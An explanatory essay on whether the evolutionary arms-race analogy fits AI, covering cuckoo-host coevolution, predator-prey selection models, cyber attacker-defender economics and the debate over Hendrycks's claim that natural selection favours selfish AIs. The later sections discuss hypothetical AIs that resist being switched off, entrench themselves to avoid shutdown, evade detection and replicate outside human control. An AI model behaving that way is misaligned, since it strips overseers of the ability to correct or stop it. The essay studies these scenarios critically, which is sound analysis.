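# How far the biological arms-race analogy applies to AI

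## What is an evolutionary arms race, and how is the idea applied to AI?

An evolutionary arms race is an escalation in which each side's adaptations select for counter-adaptations in the other. The sides may be predator and prey, parasite and host, or rivals of the same species. The zoologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs gave the idea its standard form in 1979, in *Arms races between and within species*. The name comes from politics, where rival states each build weapons because the other does. Writers on AI have since applied the idea to three contests: people who attack computer systems, including AI systems, against people who defend them; AI laboratories against each other; and AI systems against each other or against human control.

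In biology, a lineage is a population together with its ancestors and descendants. Suppose some members of a predator lineage inherit a trait that makes them better at catching prey. They leave more offspring, and the trait spreads. Because the prey now face better hunters, those that run faster or hide better leave the most offspring, and their traits spread too. The predators then catch less food with the same hunting ability, and selection on them changes again. If this continues in both directions, Dawkins and Krebs wrote, the result may be "an unstable runaway escalation".

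An evolutionary arms race pushes change in a steadier direction than ordinary adaptation does. A population that adapts only to the climate will grow thicker fur in cold periods and lose it in warm ones. *Evolutionary Arms Races and the Life-Dinner Principle* (Wadhawan, 2013) quotes Dawkins and Krebs's explanation that enemies exert a steadier pressure because "adaptations in one lineage call forth counter-adaptations in others". Governments in a military arms race watch each other and order weapons, whereas lineages change through blind selection, in which no agent chooses the variants to copy or foresees the result. Dawkins and Krebs did not suggest that most evolutionary change comes about through arms races.

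### Cuckoos and their hosts, round by round

The common cuckoo lays its eggs in the nests of smaller birds. The cuckoo chick usually hatches first and, while still blind, pushes the host's eggs out of the nest. The host parents then feed it for about five weeks and raise none of their own young from that nest. *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (Davies, 1999) uses field experiments to reconstruct the history of this contest.

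At the start, hosts accept any egg, and cuckoo eggs have not evolved to resemble theirs. Birds that cuckoos cannot use as hosts, because they nest in holes or feed their chicks on seeds, still seldom throw out a strange egg. But most European hosts that have lived with cuckoos reject eggs that look unlike their own, which is the first counter-adaptation.

Cuckoos responded to host defences by evolving eggs that resemble the host's and laying habits that help them avoid detection. Davies and a colleague tested these defences by putting model eggs into the nests of reed warblers, a common host. The warblers rejected poor matches more often than good ones, and eggs that appeared at dawn more often than eggs that appeared in the afternoon. They rejected every egg that appeared before they had started laying, and were more likely to reject eggs after seeing a stuffed cuckoo on the nest. A real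 cuckoo lays a matching egg in the afternoon, during the host's laying period, and leaves in under ten seconds. Cuckoos that specialise in dunnocks, small garden birds that reject no eggs, lay pale brown spotted eggs even though dunnock eggs are plain turquoise.

Good forgeries put the host in a bind, because a bird that rejects eggs will sometimes reject the wrong one. Davies and colleagues worked out what this costs a reed warbler with a clutch of four, counting the eggs of its own that survive:

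| | Nest without a cuckoo egg | Nest with a cuckoo egg |
|---|---|---|
| Host that accepts every egg | 4 | 0 |
| Host that tries to reject | 3.6 | 1.75 |

Rejecting eggs benefits the birds only where cuckoos lay in more than about 19% of warbler nests. Across Britain, cuckoos laid in about 6% of nests, and the warblers accepted 97% of model eggs that closely matched their own.

*How to evade a coevolving brood parasite* describes two ways that hosts can keep resisting: they can get better at telling eggs apart, or they can change the look of their own. The second defence is highly developed in the fork-tailed drongo, a host of the African cuckoo. Each drongo female lays one type of egg all her life, but the types vary enormously between females, from white to reddish-brown and from plain to heavily blotched. The cuckoos have evolved the same range. In *When perfection isn't enough*, Lund,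 Dixit and colleagues (2023) found the match so close that the researchers sometimes overlooked a cuckoo egg until it hatched. Yet this mimicry helps the cuckoos surprisingly little, because a cuckoo's egg seldom matches those of the particular drongo whose nest she lays in. From 114 egg-swapping experiments and a simulation, Lund and colleagues predicted that drongos would reject 93.7% of cuckoo eggs. The simulation paired eggs at random, so the true figure would be lower if cuckoos can choose nests where their eggs match.

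The race has also progressed unevenly. Some hosts of the common cuckoo can spot a foreign egg but will still feed a cuckoo chick six times their own weight. Dawkins and Krebs hoped the arms-race idea would help explain this puzzle. *Thicker eggshells are not predicted by host egg ejection behaviour* notes that the race has extended to the chicks in other cuckoo species, with some hosts rejecting them and some cuckoo chicks coming to resemble the host's young.

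Davies's findings suggest that a species' defences can change without evolving. At Wicken Fen in England, cuckoos laid eggs in 22% of reed warbler nests in 1985 and 2 to 6% a decade later. Over the same period, the share of nests where warblers rejected a badly matched egg fell from 75% to 25%. That is too fast for genetic change, so individual birds probably defend their nests less when they see fewer cuckoos.

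### The kinds of race, and what sets the pace

Dawkins and Krebs classified arms races in two independent ways. A race is asymmetric when the sides improve at different things and symmetric when both improve at the same thing. It can also run between species or within one. Cuckoos and their hosts are in an asymmetric race between species, in which cuckoos get better at forging eggs and hosts get better at detecting the forgeries. Within a species, Dawkins and Krebs gave the example of queen and worker ants, which conflict over how the colony divides its investment among offspring. This example is awkward because both sides share a gene pool.

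Males that compete with each other for females are in a symmetric race within a species. Dawkins and Krebs thought such races might explain Cope's rule, the tendency of lineages to evolve larger bodies, and even some extinctions. They expected symmetric races between species to matter little, since competing species tend to diverge. Two bird species that compete for the same seeds, for example, can evolve different beaks and eat different seeds. Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues (2014) likewise argue in *Running with the Red Queen* that as competitors diverge, the contest weakens and so does the selection that drove it.

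How fast a side evolves depends partly on the strength of selection, meaning how much an individual's relative reproductive success changes when a trait changes slightly. *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey* (McLean, Herberstein and Kokko, 2024) defines this for prey as −(dW/dp)/W, where W is fitness and p is the chance that an attack succeeds. The formula for predators has no minus sign, because they gain when p rises. The warbler figures roughly illustrate the idea. A host that rejects cuckoo eggs keeps about 9% more eggs than one that accepts them when cuckoos lay in 30% of nests, but about 7% fewer when they lay in 6%. The life–dinner principle holds that selection is stronger on prey, and that prey should therefore lead predators, because prey that fail to escape die, while predators that fail to catch them lose only a meal.

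Generation time, the time from one round of copying and selection to the next, also matters because a shorter one allows more rounds of change in the same number of years. It is about a year for a small songbird and far less for a bacterium.

Both sides can keep changing without either getting anywhere. Biologists call this Red Queen dynamics: continual change on both sides that leaves neither with a lasting relative gain. Leigh Van Valen introduced the name in 1973, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. Brockhurst and colleagues distinguish three forms of it, and only one is an arms race in the usual sense:

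- In the escalatory form, each side is under selection to exceed the other on a single scale, such as toxin against resistance to toxin.
- In the fluctuating form, parasites adapt to whichever type of host is common, rare types then do better and become common, and the parasites follow. Nothing escalates.
- In the chase form, the victim evolves away from its exploiter in any of several directions and the exploiter evolves after it.

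The same two species can switch between escalation and fluctuation. Brockhurst and colleagues describe experiments with a soil bacterium and a virus that infects it. In nutrient-rich liquid, the two escalated at first, then began to fluctuate as resistance increasingly reduced the bacterium's fitness. In soil, where resistance reduced fitness more, they fluctuated from the beginning. Constant change on both sides therefore doesn't show that either is becoming more formidable.

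### Abrams's objection

The ecologist Peter Abrams objected in 1986 that the analogy often fails even in biology. In an arms race, each improvement by one side makes a counter-improvement more worthwhile for the other, but this does not generally happen in mathematical models of predators and prey.

When prey become harder to catch, their predators may not evolve a lasting counter-adaptation, because population sizes can change instead. If hares become twice as hard to catch, hungry foxes die sooner and breed less, so there are soon fewer foxes and more hares. If hare numbers double, each fox meets twice as many hares, catches half the proportion it used to, and eats exactly as much as before. A slightly faster fox then gains as many extra hares as it would have before the hares improved, and its speed has the same drawbacks, so selection on foxes returns to what it was.

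In a simple model of foxes and hares, the level at which the foxes' hunting ability settles does not depend on how hard the hares are to catch. Let c be a fox's hunting ability, v the hares' vulnerability and N the number of hares, and let a fox's catch be proportional to c × v × N. Let e be the factor that converts catches into offspring, and d(c) the fox's death rate, which rises with c because speed has drawbacks. The fox population is steady when births equal deaths, or ecvN = d(c). Selection stops changing hunting ability when a small increase in it would add as many deaths as births, or evN = d′(c). Combining the two equations gives c × d′(c) = d(c), which does not contain v.

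The result depends on stable populations and a catch that multiplies in this way. Abrams later found that when numbers rise and fall in sustained cycles, predators often do evolve to catch more in response to better-defended prey. The result also doesn't hold in reverse, since prey in the stable version of the model always respond to better predators. The objection is therefore compatible with one-sided evolution, in which prey respond to predators but predators don't respond to prey, and field evidence seems to fit this pattern. The 2022 review *Defence mitigation by predators of chemically defended prey* found little evidence in most cases that predators evolve in response to their prey.

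### Three contests in AI

Applying the idea to AI requires counterparts for lineage, generation, inheritance and fitness. The table lists the most natural candidates. "Weights" are the numbers inside a model that are learned during training and determine its behaviour.

| | Cuckoos and hosts | Attackers and defenders | Laboratory against laboratory | AI systems against each other or human control |
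|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage | A cuckoo strain; a host species | A family of attack methods; a line of defences | A laboratory's series of models | Models or agents with a common ancestor; a line of oversight methods |
| Generation | One breeding cycle | From one reworked attack or patch to the next | From one major model to the next | From one round of copying or retraining to the next |
| Inheritance | Genes | Reused code, known tricks, records of past attacks | Code, data, staff know-how | Copied weights, saved instructions, training text from earlier models |
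| Fitness | Surviving young | How widely people reuse the attack or install the defence | Money, chips and staff for the next model | Number of copies in service |
| Kind of race | Asymmetric | Asymmetric | Symmetric | Symmetric among AI systems, asymmetric against human control |
| No clear counterpart | – | Separate lineages | Reproduction | Reproduction without human choice |

In AI, the contest between attackers and defenders most closely resembles the one between cuckoos and the warblers they parasitize. Someone finds a prompt that gets a chatbot to give instructions its developer has forbidden, the developer trains the next version to refuse, and someone else finds a new prompt. Each move changes what works for the other side, which is central to the mechanism described in 1979. But unlike cuckoos and warblers, which can't exchange genes, attackers and defenders read the same research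 and often run the same models, and both can use a program that finds flaws in software.

Abrams's reasoning also applies here. If a bank strengthens its security, attackers may move on to a hospital, much as cuckoos can turn to new hosts when the old ones start rejecting eggs. A company that tightens its checks after a break-in and loosens them a year later has changed its behavior without evolving, as the Wicken Fen warblers did.

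The rivalry between AI laboratories is symmetric, and its course depends on which kind of symmetric rivalry in biology it resembles. Laboratories should escalate if they are like males competing for the same mates, but if they are like species competing for food, they should move toward different products and customers, and the competition should ease. Which comparison fits better probably depends on whether the laboratories believe there is a single prize for arriving first. Reproduction is the weak point of both comparisons, because laboratories do not produce offspring laboratories in any regular way. A handful of firms is also a very small population for selection to work on. The original, political arms race may be a better model for them.

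Biological language is meant most literally in the third contest, which includes Dan Hendrycks's 2023 argument that natural selection favours AIs over humans. Weights can be copied exactly, variants differ in how many copies stay in service, and those differences can carry over to the next generation, so the conditions for selection are present. Still, people and companies mostly decide which models to train, copy and retire. This is domestication, like dog breeding, and a trait can spread only if it pleases the breeder or escapes the breeder's notice. The nearest AI equivalent to the cuckoo, which succeeds without anyone's approval, would be the ecosystem scenario, in which AI systems copy themselves and compete outside human control.

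## Do unequal stakes decide whether attackers or defenders lead?

Under the life–dinner principle, prey should lead the arms race because they have more to lose than their predators. Dawkins and Krebs, adapting a line from Aesop, wrote that the rabbit outruns the fox because it is "running for his life while the fox is only running for his dinner" (quoted in Wiktionary's *life-dinner principle*). A mutation that makes foxes lose races can persist, since a slow fox may breed before it starves, but one that makes rabbits lose races should disappear sooner.

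Dawkins himself supplied the main counterargument in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982). If foxes are rare, most rabbits never race one, and a slow rabbit usually dies of something else, but every fox has to catch rabbits all its life. This is the rare-enemy principle, which holds that a species evolves little defence against an enemy its members seldom meet. The two principles favour opposite sides, and for four decades biologists debated them mostly through verbal arguments.

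### Both principles in one model

McLean and colleagues put the two principles into one model and asked how much longer an animal would live if attacks went slightly more in its favour. The model uses these quantities, with x for prey and y for predators:

- N_x and N_y are the numbers of prey and predators.
- a is the number of attacks each predator makes per unit of time.
- p is the share of attacks that kill.
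- μ_x and μ_y are background death rates, covering prey deaths unrelated to this predator and predator deaths unrelated to hunger.
- b is the predator's sensitivity to starvation, or how steeply its death rate climbs as its catch falls.

Each prey animal faces aN_y/N_x attacks per unit of time, so its death rate is μ_x + apN_y/N_x. A predator catches ap prey per unit of time, and its death rate is μ_y + b/(ap), which means that a missed meal matters little to a good hunter and a lot to a poor one. Average lifespan is one divided by the death rate, and the model treats fitness as proportional to lifespan. The strength of selection on each side is then:

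S_x = aN_y / (μ_x N_x + apN_y)

S_y = b / (bp + μ_y ap²)

Selection is stronger on prey only when

b < (ap)² × (N_y/N_x) × (μ_y/μ_x).

Suppose a = 1, p = 0.5, b = 0.1 and both background death rates are 1. With equal numbers of predators and prey, selection is 0.67 on prey and 0.33 on predators, so the life–dinner principle holds. This means that lowering attack success by one percentage point would lengthen a prey animal's life by about 0.67%, while raising it by one point would lengthen a predator's by about 0.33%. With ten prey per predator, selection on prey drops to 0.095 while selection on predators stays at 0.33. The advantage reverses even though the prey still dies if it loses a race and the predator still loses only one meal. For these values, the reversal happens at 2.5 prey per predator, and in nature prey usually outnumber their predators, often by far more than that.

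The result supports the life–dinner principle even less if nothing else kills either side, because selection is then exactly 1/p on both, whatever the value of b. Predators that tolerate hunger live longer than those that starve easily, so one of them needs a larger gain in lifespan to have the same advantage over others of its kind. The same improvement in hunting gives hunger-tolerant predators that larger gain, so the harm done by a single failed hunt doesn't affect the strength of selection.

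### What happens as one side pulls ahead

Knowing that one side is under strong selection isn't enough to predict how far ahead it will get, so McLean and colleagues built a second model. In it, both species evolve running speed, and the faster animal wins each encounter. Speeds within each species follow a bell curve with the same spread, so attacks succeed half the time when the average speeds are equal.

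Selection in this model weakens on both sides as one pulls ahead. When the average predator is two standard deviations faster than the average prey, about 92% of attacks succeed, and a small gain in speed by either species changes the chance of a catch only 37% as much as it would if they were equally fast. Faster predators gain little because most attacks already succeed, and faster prey gain little because an animal slightly faster than its neighbours is still usually caught.

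Often both species kept getting faster at the same rate, and attack success settled at an intermediate value. Prey led where predators were relatively common, and predators led where prey greatly outnumbered them. Attack success could settle close to 100% but never close to zero. Predators that nearly always fail are under strong selection to improve, whereas prey that are almost always caught when attacked can be under weaker selection if they are so abundant that few are ever attacked.

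The model assumes that speed has no drawbacks, that population sizes are fixed, and that there is one species on each side, so it omits the trade-offs and changing numbers on which Abrams's objection rests. The field evidence is mixed. McLean and colleagues cite studies of food webs in which traits for catching food evolved faster than traits for avoiding capture. That fits the rare-enemy principle but is in tension with the 2022 review of chemically defended prey, which found little sign that predators evolve in response.

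### Cyber attackers as predators

McLean and colleagues wrote about animals, so applying their model to computer security is an inference. The closest matches are probably these:

| In the model | In cyber attack and defence |
|---|---|
| Prey (N_x) | Organisations that attackers could target |
| Predators (N_y) | Attackers |
| Attack rate (a) | Attacks each attacker launches in a month |
| Attack success (p) | Share of attacks that get in |
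| Sensitivity to starvation (b) | How readily attackers quit when their attacks fail |
| Background deaths (μ_x, μ_y) | Organisations closing, or attackers stopping, for unrelated reasons |

The model assumes that every successful attack kills, but a breach rarely destroys a company. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (Li and Zhu, 2025) describes a shift in security design from trying to prevent every intrusion to building systems that keep working under attack and recover afterwards. If only a fraction f of breaches is fatal, the right-hand side of the condition is multiplied by f.

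The other differences have opposing effects. Targets outnumber attackers, which weakens the pressure on each defender. Attackers lose little when an attack fails, so they are under less pressure too. Automation raises the attack rate, so defenders face more attacks, and attackers can find enough victims without a higher success rate. The table below starts with the worked example and adds these differences cumulatively, one per row.

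| Change | Selection on defenders | Selection on attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers, every breach fatal | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Ten targets per attacker | 0.095 | 0.33 |
| Each attacker launches ten times as many attacks | 0.67 | 0.039 |
| One breach in a hundred is fatal | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| Attackers are a tenth as sensitive to failure | 0.010 | 0.004 |

The side under stronger pressure changes at every step. These values are invented, and others would give a different pattern, so without real estimates of all of them, we can't tell from unequal stakes who should lead.

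Security people say that attackers need to succeed only once, while defenders must succeed every time. This saying and the life–dinner principle both start from the fact that an attacker loses little by failing, but they favor opposite sides. Dawkins and Krebs inferred that attackers would be under less pressure to improve, whereas the saying is about how many tries attackers get. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one breach, even if neither side evolves or learns anything.

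So the saying describes a different asymmetry, related to the attack rate and the number of ways in. It is also incomplete, because once an intruder is inside a network, the defender needs to detect them only once. An intruder who has to take ten steps, each with a 10% chance of detection, has only a 35% chance of finishing unseen.

### What AI does to the balance

*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) predicted that advanced AI would help attackers more than defenders in the short term. Attackers can use many defensive tools, such as programs that find flaws. They can also use unreliable AI sooner than defenders can. If an AI-written attack fails, they run it again, but a faulty AI-written patch can take down the system it was meant to protect.

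Defenders also need time to install a fix everywhere once it is written. Guo and colleagues cite an average of 471 days for hospital systems. In that time, attackers can study the published fix, work out the flaw and attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Faster discovery of flaws makes this worse unless installation speeds up too.

They thought the advantage might shift to defenders in the longer term, because defenders could get early access to new models, automate writing and checking patches, and use AI to prove mathematically that software lacks certain kinds of flaw. As easy flaws disappear, new ones become harder to find. They gave reasons for this forecast but no date. Most of the AI attacks on software that they found in 2025 were still research demonstrations, although AI-assisted fraud was already widespread.

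By August 2026, some of the companies building the models were saying that defenders already had their opportunity. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports on an open letter whose signatories expected AI attacks to become more numerous and more complicated within months. They also wrote of a "defenders' window" for fixing weaknesses that had accumulated for years. They agree with Guo and colleagues about the mechanism, but think the outcome depends on how quickly defenders act.

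Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, asks a narrower question that is easier to pin down: how much does one more unit of AI investment achieve for each side? He defines a ratio R, which is the increase in the chance of a breach from one more unit of attacker investment, divided by the decrease from one more unit of defender investment. Above 1, the attacker's next unit does more. Before either side has invested in AI, the ratio is

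R₀ = αN^ρ / (δ₀s[1 + γ(N − 1)]).

The six quantities are:

- α, how much the first unit of AI strengthens an attack;
- N, the number of attack surfaces, meaning separate ways in such as email, laptops and cloud accounts;
- δ₀, how effective defensive AI is before attackers adapt to it;
- s, the breadth of the warning signals the defender collects;
- γ, from 0 to 1, how far a warning on one surface helps detection on the others;
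- ρ, from 0 to 1, how thinly extra surfaces spread the defender's capacity to act on warnings.

If α = 1, δ₀s = 2 and ρ = 1, then R₀ is 0.5 with one surface, and the defender's next unit does twice as much as the attacker's. With ten surfaces and no shared warnings, R₀ rises to 5. It returns to 0.5 if warnings carry over fully, and even at γ = 0.5 it is only about 0.91. A company whose email and cloud teams never talk to each other could therefore gain more from having them share warnings than from buying either team a better product.

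R then rises as the defender invests more, for any given level of attacker investment. This is the "discount" in the paper's title. Attackers adapt to whatever defenders deploy, and they gain more from evasion when there is more to evade. If a bank installs AI that screens emails for fraud, criminals gain by using AI to write emails that pass the screen. Abrams found that this kind of feedback is often missing between predators and prey. In Bono's model it can also stop, because a strong enough defence eventually makes further AI attacks unprofitable.

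R describes what each side's spending achieves, so it has no term for what the defender loses or the attacker gains from a breach. These stakes affect how much each side chooses to spend, which in turn affects the chance of a breach. In Bono's model, if the loss from a breach quadruples while the attacker's investment stays fixed, a defender who spends optimally halves the chance of a breach. Other things equal, a defender with more to lose will be safer than one with less, but may still be losing to an attacker who gets more from each dollar spent.

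The model's assumptions limit its reliability. Bono uses a standard contest formula, in which the odds of a breach depend on the attacker's strength relative to the defender's. He treats all surfaces as alike, although real attackers look for the weakest, and he fixes γ in advance without counting the resources the defender would need for it. When attackers get in through a supplier's compromised software, shared warnings can't stop the initial compromise and can only help catch what the attackers do next. Bono also doesn't estimate any of the six quantities from data, so the formula shows whether raising each one helps attackers or defenders, but not which side is ahead.

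### Threats that nobody has met yet

The analogy with AI fails most because natural selection responds only to losses already suffered. Birds on the Pacific island of Guam had lived without predators and lost their defences, which presumably took resources to maintain. The brown tree snake then arrived and wiped them out (Queller and Strassmann 2018, *Evolutionary Conflict*). Selection could not have prepared the birds for a future danger, however great, but a person who had heard about the snake could have started checking cargo.

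Cryptography provided an example of such foresight in 2026. A year earlier, Guo and colleagues had excluded cryptographic attacks from their analysis because they considered them beyond AI's capabilities. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, reported that researchers using one of the company's models had found a way to significantly weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. They had also found a new attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, though neither finding affected systems in use.

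The December findings were more serious. In a joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They saw no immediate threat to the public, but both brought forward their own move to the US government's post-quantum standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems. The weaknesses do not affect those standards, which use newer methods based on different mathematics.

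Neither company reported being attacked through the weaknesses. In the model's terms, p hadn't changed for anyone, and there were no losses for selection to act on. The companies acted because their own tests showed what someone else might soon be able to do. They gave this reason themselves, noting that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research.

It is a favourable case, though. Both companies had already planned to move, because a sufficiently powerful quantum computer would break much of today's encryption anyway, so the discovery changed the date of the move. They also knew exactly what they had found. Because they are withholding the details, everyone else has to act largely on trust.

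Attackers can plan too. In an advisory quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), the US National Security Agency warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Switching standards protects future messages but not those an adversary has already copied. No one can be sure that the new standards will hold either, so Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, draws a lesson about agility, the ability to replace one algorithm with another quickly. Agility defends against threats no one has yet identified, and it is hard to see how blind selection could favour such a defence before the first of those threats arrived.

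Defenders who can foresee a threat may still spend too little to prevent it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) models institutions whose AI systems can pass a failure on to one another. Each institution considers only its own losses, not those it would cause others, so together they spend too little on prevention. The shortfall is larger when a failure would spread more widely. The numbers are illustrative, but the incentive is common because a firm pays the whole cost of a safer system and gets only part of the benefit.

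Bono argues that private defence can also attract too much money, because a well-defended firm may divert attackers to its neighbours. The two claims are compatible, since firms overspend on defences that divert an attack and underspend on those that stop it spreading or warn others about it. Bono argues for this pattern informally and doesn't derive it from his model. Replacing old cryptography partly resembles the second kind of defence, because two organisations can't use a new standard with each other until both support it. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which seven other large technology companies also signed, urged organisations to speed up the move "as soon as possible" but set no shared deadline.

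## What changes when the competitors are designed and can plan?

Anthropic and OpenAI could prepare for an attack that nobody had yet made, which no prey species can do. People have even more control over the contest among AI systems, because they decide which competitors to build. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety makes the best-known argument that this control won't be enough. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour, so the most influential AIs will probably be selfish.

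### From variation to selfishness

For the first premise, Hendrycks uses three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out. He thinks AI development meets all of them:

- Individuals vary. Armies, companies and private users want different things from AI, so many systems with different goals and abilities will exist.
- Later individuals resemble earlier ones, which Hendrycks calls retention. Developers modify existing models, and even when they train a new one from scratch they reuse data and designs.
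- Some variants spread more than others, which is differential fitness. Customers adopt AIs that are cheaper or more accurate, and competitors imitate them.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads an AI's own information, such as its weights or code, at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends this. Cuckoos are selfish in this sense, and so is an AI that takes over someone's job and leaves them unemployed. The definition is so broad that a world full of selfish AIs might contain none that want power.

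To support the second premise, Hendrycks imagines two AIs. One is easy to switch off. The other is so entangled in a company's daily work that switching it off would be a nuisance, so it is more likely to survive. Similarly, an AI told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told not to break it. Animals sometimes help others, mostly relatives or partners who return the favour. Hendrycks doubts that either mechanism would protect people, because AIs would have more in common with each other than with humans, and humans would have little to offer a system that outperforms them at everything.

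The economist Tyler Cowen complained in 2023 that the argument lacked a formal model. Hendrycks does cite the Price equation, a general description of how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is an individual's score on the trait, w is the number of successors it leaves, and Δz is the average difference in score between the individual and its successors. A bar marks a population average. The first term measures selection, and the second measures any change in the trait as it passes from individuals to their successors.

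Suppose half of all AI models resist being switched off. If resisters leave an average of 1.2 successors each and other models leave 0.8, resisters will make up 60% of the next generation. If customers dislike resisters and the two figures swap, they will make up 40%. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, so we can't use them to predict which will happen.

Developers can also change the second term. Suppose resisters spread to 60%, but developers then retrain a quarter of them to accept being switched off. The share falls to 45%, and the trait declines even though selection favours it. In biology this term is usually small, because mutations aren't directed. A stricter version of the conditions in Hendrycks's appendix requires variation to carry over "without developmental bias", and deliberate retraining is such a bias. But retraining only works on habits that developers notice.

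### How long is an AI generation?

Hendrycks expects AI to evolve quickly because its generations will be short. Several could fit into a few minutes, he writes, and millions or billions into a human lifetime. Eighty years contain about 42 million minutes and 2.5 billion seconds, so billions of generations would require a new one at least every two or three seconds. Several things could count as a generation, and they give very different rates. The lengths in this table are only illustrative:

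| What counts as a generation | Length | Number in 80 years | What selection can act on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training step | 3 seconds | 840 million | Nothing, if a single set of weights is changing |
| A new copy of an agent | 1 minute | 42 million | Only differences that copies pass on |
| A new variant that passes a test | 1 hour | 700,000 | Differences that affect the test result |
| A model release | 4 months | 240 | Differences that matter to developers and customers |

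A training step is more like an animal learning something than like an animal having offspring. Copying an agent is closer to reproduction, but selection can't act on a thousand identical copies. The copies would have to become different, for example by keeping separate memories or rewriting their own instructions, and pass those differences on. The third row describes systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental program in which coding agents rewrite their own code and test scores largely determine which versions leave descendants. Each generation takes at least as long as the tests. Selection therefore has the least effect in the very short generations.

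However, designed systems may not need many generations. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models a population in a changing environment. The best strategy used to be to choose a certain action 40% of the time, but now it is 60%. One individual in 10,000 already does this. In the Darwinian version, the others pass on their old behaviour unchanged, and the population improves only as the rare type outbreeds them. In the second version, the others also learn, closing a tenth of their remaining gap to 60% in each generation, and their successors inherit the improvement. In the third, which Lo and Zhao call agent-directed, the others also try a variant before they learn, which closes a random share of the gap, up to half.

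In the Darwinian version of the model, the population took about 145 generations to recover 99% of its lost growth. It took 22 with inherited learning and 6.2 with agent-directed search, or 3.9 when the search tried ten variants per generation. Much of the Darwinian delay comes from waiting for a rare type to become common. By Lo and Zhao's formula, each tenfold drop in that type's starting share adds roughly 28 generations. The model somewhat overstates the speed of search, because every variant moves in the right direction and only the distance is random. Still, each agent-directed generation could last 23 times as long as a Darwinian one before search lost its speed advantage.

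Evolving faster isn't always an advantage. In 2003 the biologists Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann studied mutualism, in which two species both gain from cooperating but may disagree over how to divide the gains. They found that the slower-evolving species can end up with the larger share, and called this the Red King effect. Slow evolution works like a refusal to bargain. The faster species adapts to its partner before the partner has changed much, and it accepts a smaller share because that is better than no cooperation.

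Carl Veller and colleagues found in 2017 that faster evolution helps in antagonistic relationships, such as that between parasite and host, whatever makes it faster. In mutualism, they found that the slower side's advantage came mainly from weaker selection, and that generation time had little effect. Short generations would therefore help AIs against humans if the two were already antagonists, but Hendrycks can't use short generations to show that AIs and humans will become antagonists.

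Selection depends on whether models with a certain trait leave more successors than models without it, and the speed of AI progress, though fast, doesn't measure that. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that the length of task models can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months. It measures length by the time a skilled person would need, and most of the tasks involve software. Engineers could produce the same doubling by improving a single line of models that had no rivals.

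### Dogs, aircraft and reactors

Dog breeding meets Lewontin's conditions too. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich give this example in *The Selfish Machine?* to argue that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. AI development fits the broad sense, which includes breeding, but the evidence that selection produces selfishness comes from the narrower sense, blind selection.

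They argue that to predict which traits will spread, we need to know who controls reproduction and whether anyone is choosing with a purpose. Today's AI is domesticated by this test, but that doesn't mean it is safe. People have bred dogs to be vicious, and an army could select its AIs for being lethal.

The engineer Eric Drexler similarly objects that machine learning selects for performance on tasks, not for survival. Training favours a tendency towards self-preservation only if it improves the score. This objection is strong for training itself but weaker for the period afterwards, when companies and customers decide which trained models to keep.

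Hendrycks argues in his appendix that AI developers, like breeders under competitive pressure, have little freedom, because a company that turns down a profitable but risky AI may lose to one that accepts it. On this view, nearly all commercial AI development already counts as natural selection. He points out that developers gave up programs with rules people could inspect, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, for deep-learning systems that perform better but that nobody fully understands.

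Boudry and Friederich reply that competition can also reward safety. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, although some critics had predicted that competing operators would let safety standards slip. Both industries have strict regulators, and a plane crash is hard to hide. The examples show that competition can improve safety when failures are visible and expensive, but it isn't clear that failures of AI systems will be either.

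Boudry and Friederich concede that AI differs from technologies such as reactors and aircraft in two ways. Engineers know the main ways a reactor can fail, such as losing coolant, whereas a general-purpose AI could do harm in so many ways that regulators may not think of them all. Engineers also understand reactors and aircraft much better than they understand deep learning. Boudry and Friederich argue that neither difference makes selection blind, since breeders selected for traits for centuries without knowing how inheritance worked. But full control over reproduction evidently doesn't rule out harmful surprises, since they also mention that breeders sometimes ended up with poisonous potatoes after reactivating a dormant gene.

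### The exchange in PNAS

In 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels addressed this question in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Their abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which they don't. These correspond closely to what Boudry and Friederich call domestication and going feral.

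The three expect AI to evolve much faster than organisms do. It can inherit what earlier versions learned and improve by design, as the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research noted in announcing the paper. AI could also borrow code, much as bacteria pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from quite different bacteria. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* explains how a language model might work out what it needs to survive and replicate, then find code that does it. Boudry and Friederich had also discussed borrowing, but as a reason to doubt the Darwinian picture, because lineages are hard to separate when everyone copies from everyone else. Both points seem right, since borrowing speeds up change but makes it harder to attribute that change to competition between lineages.

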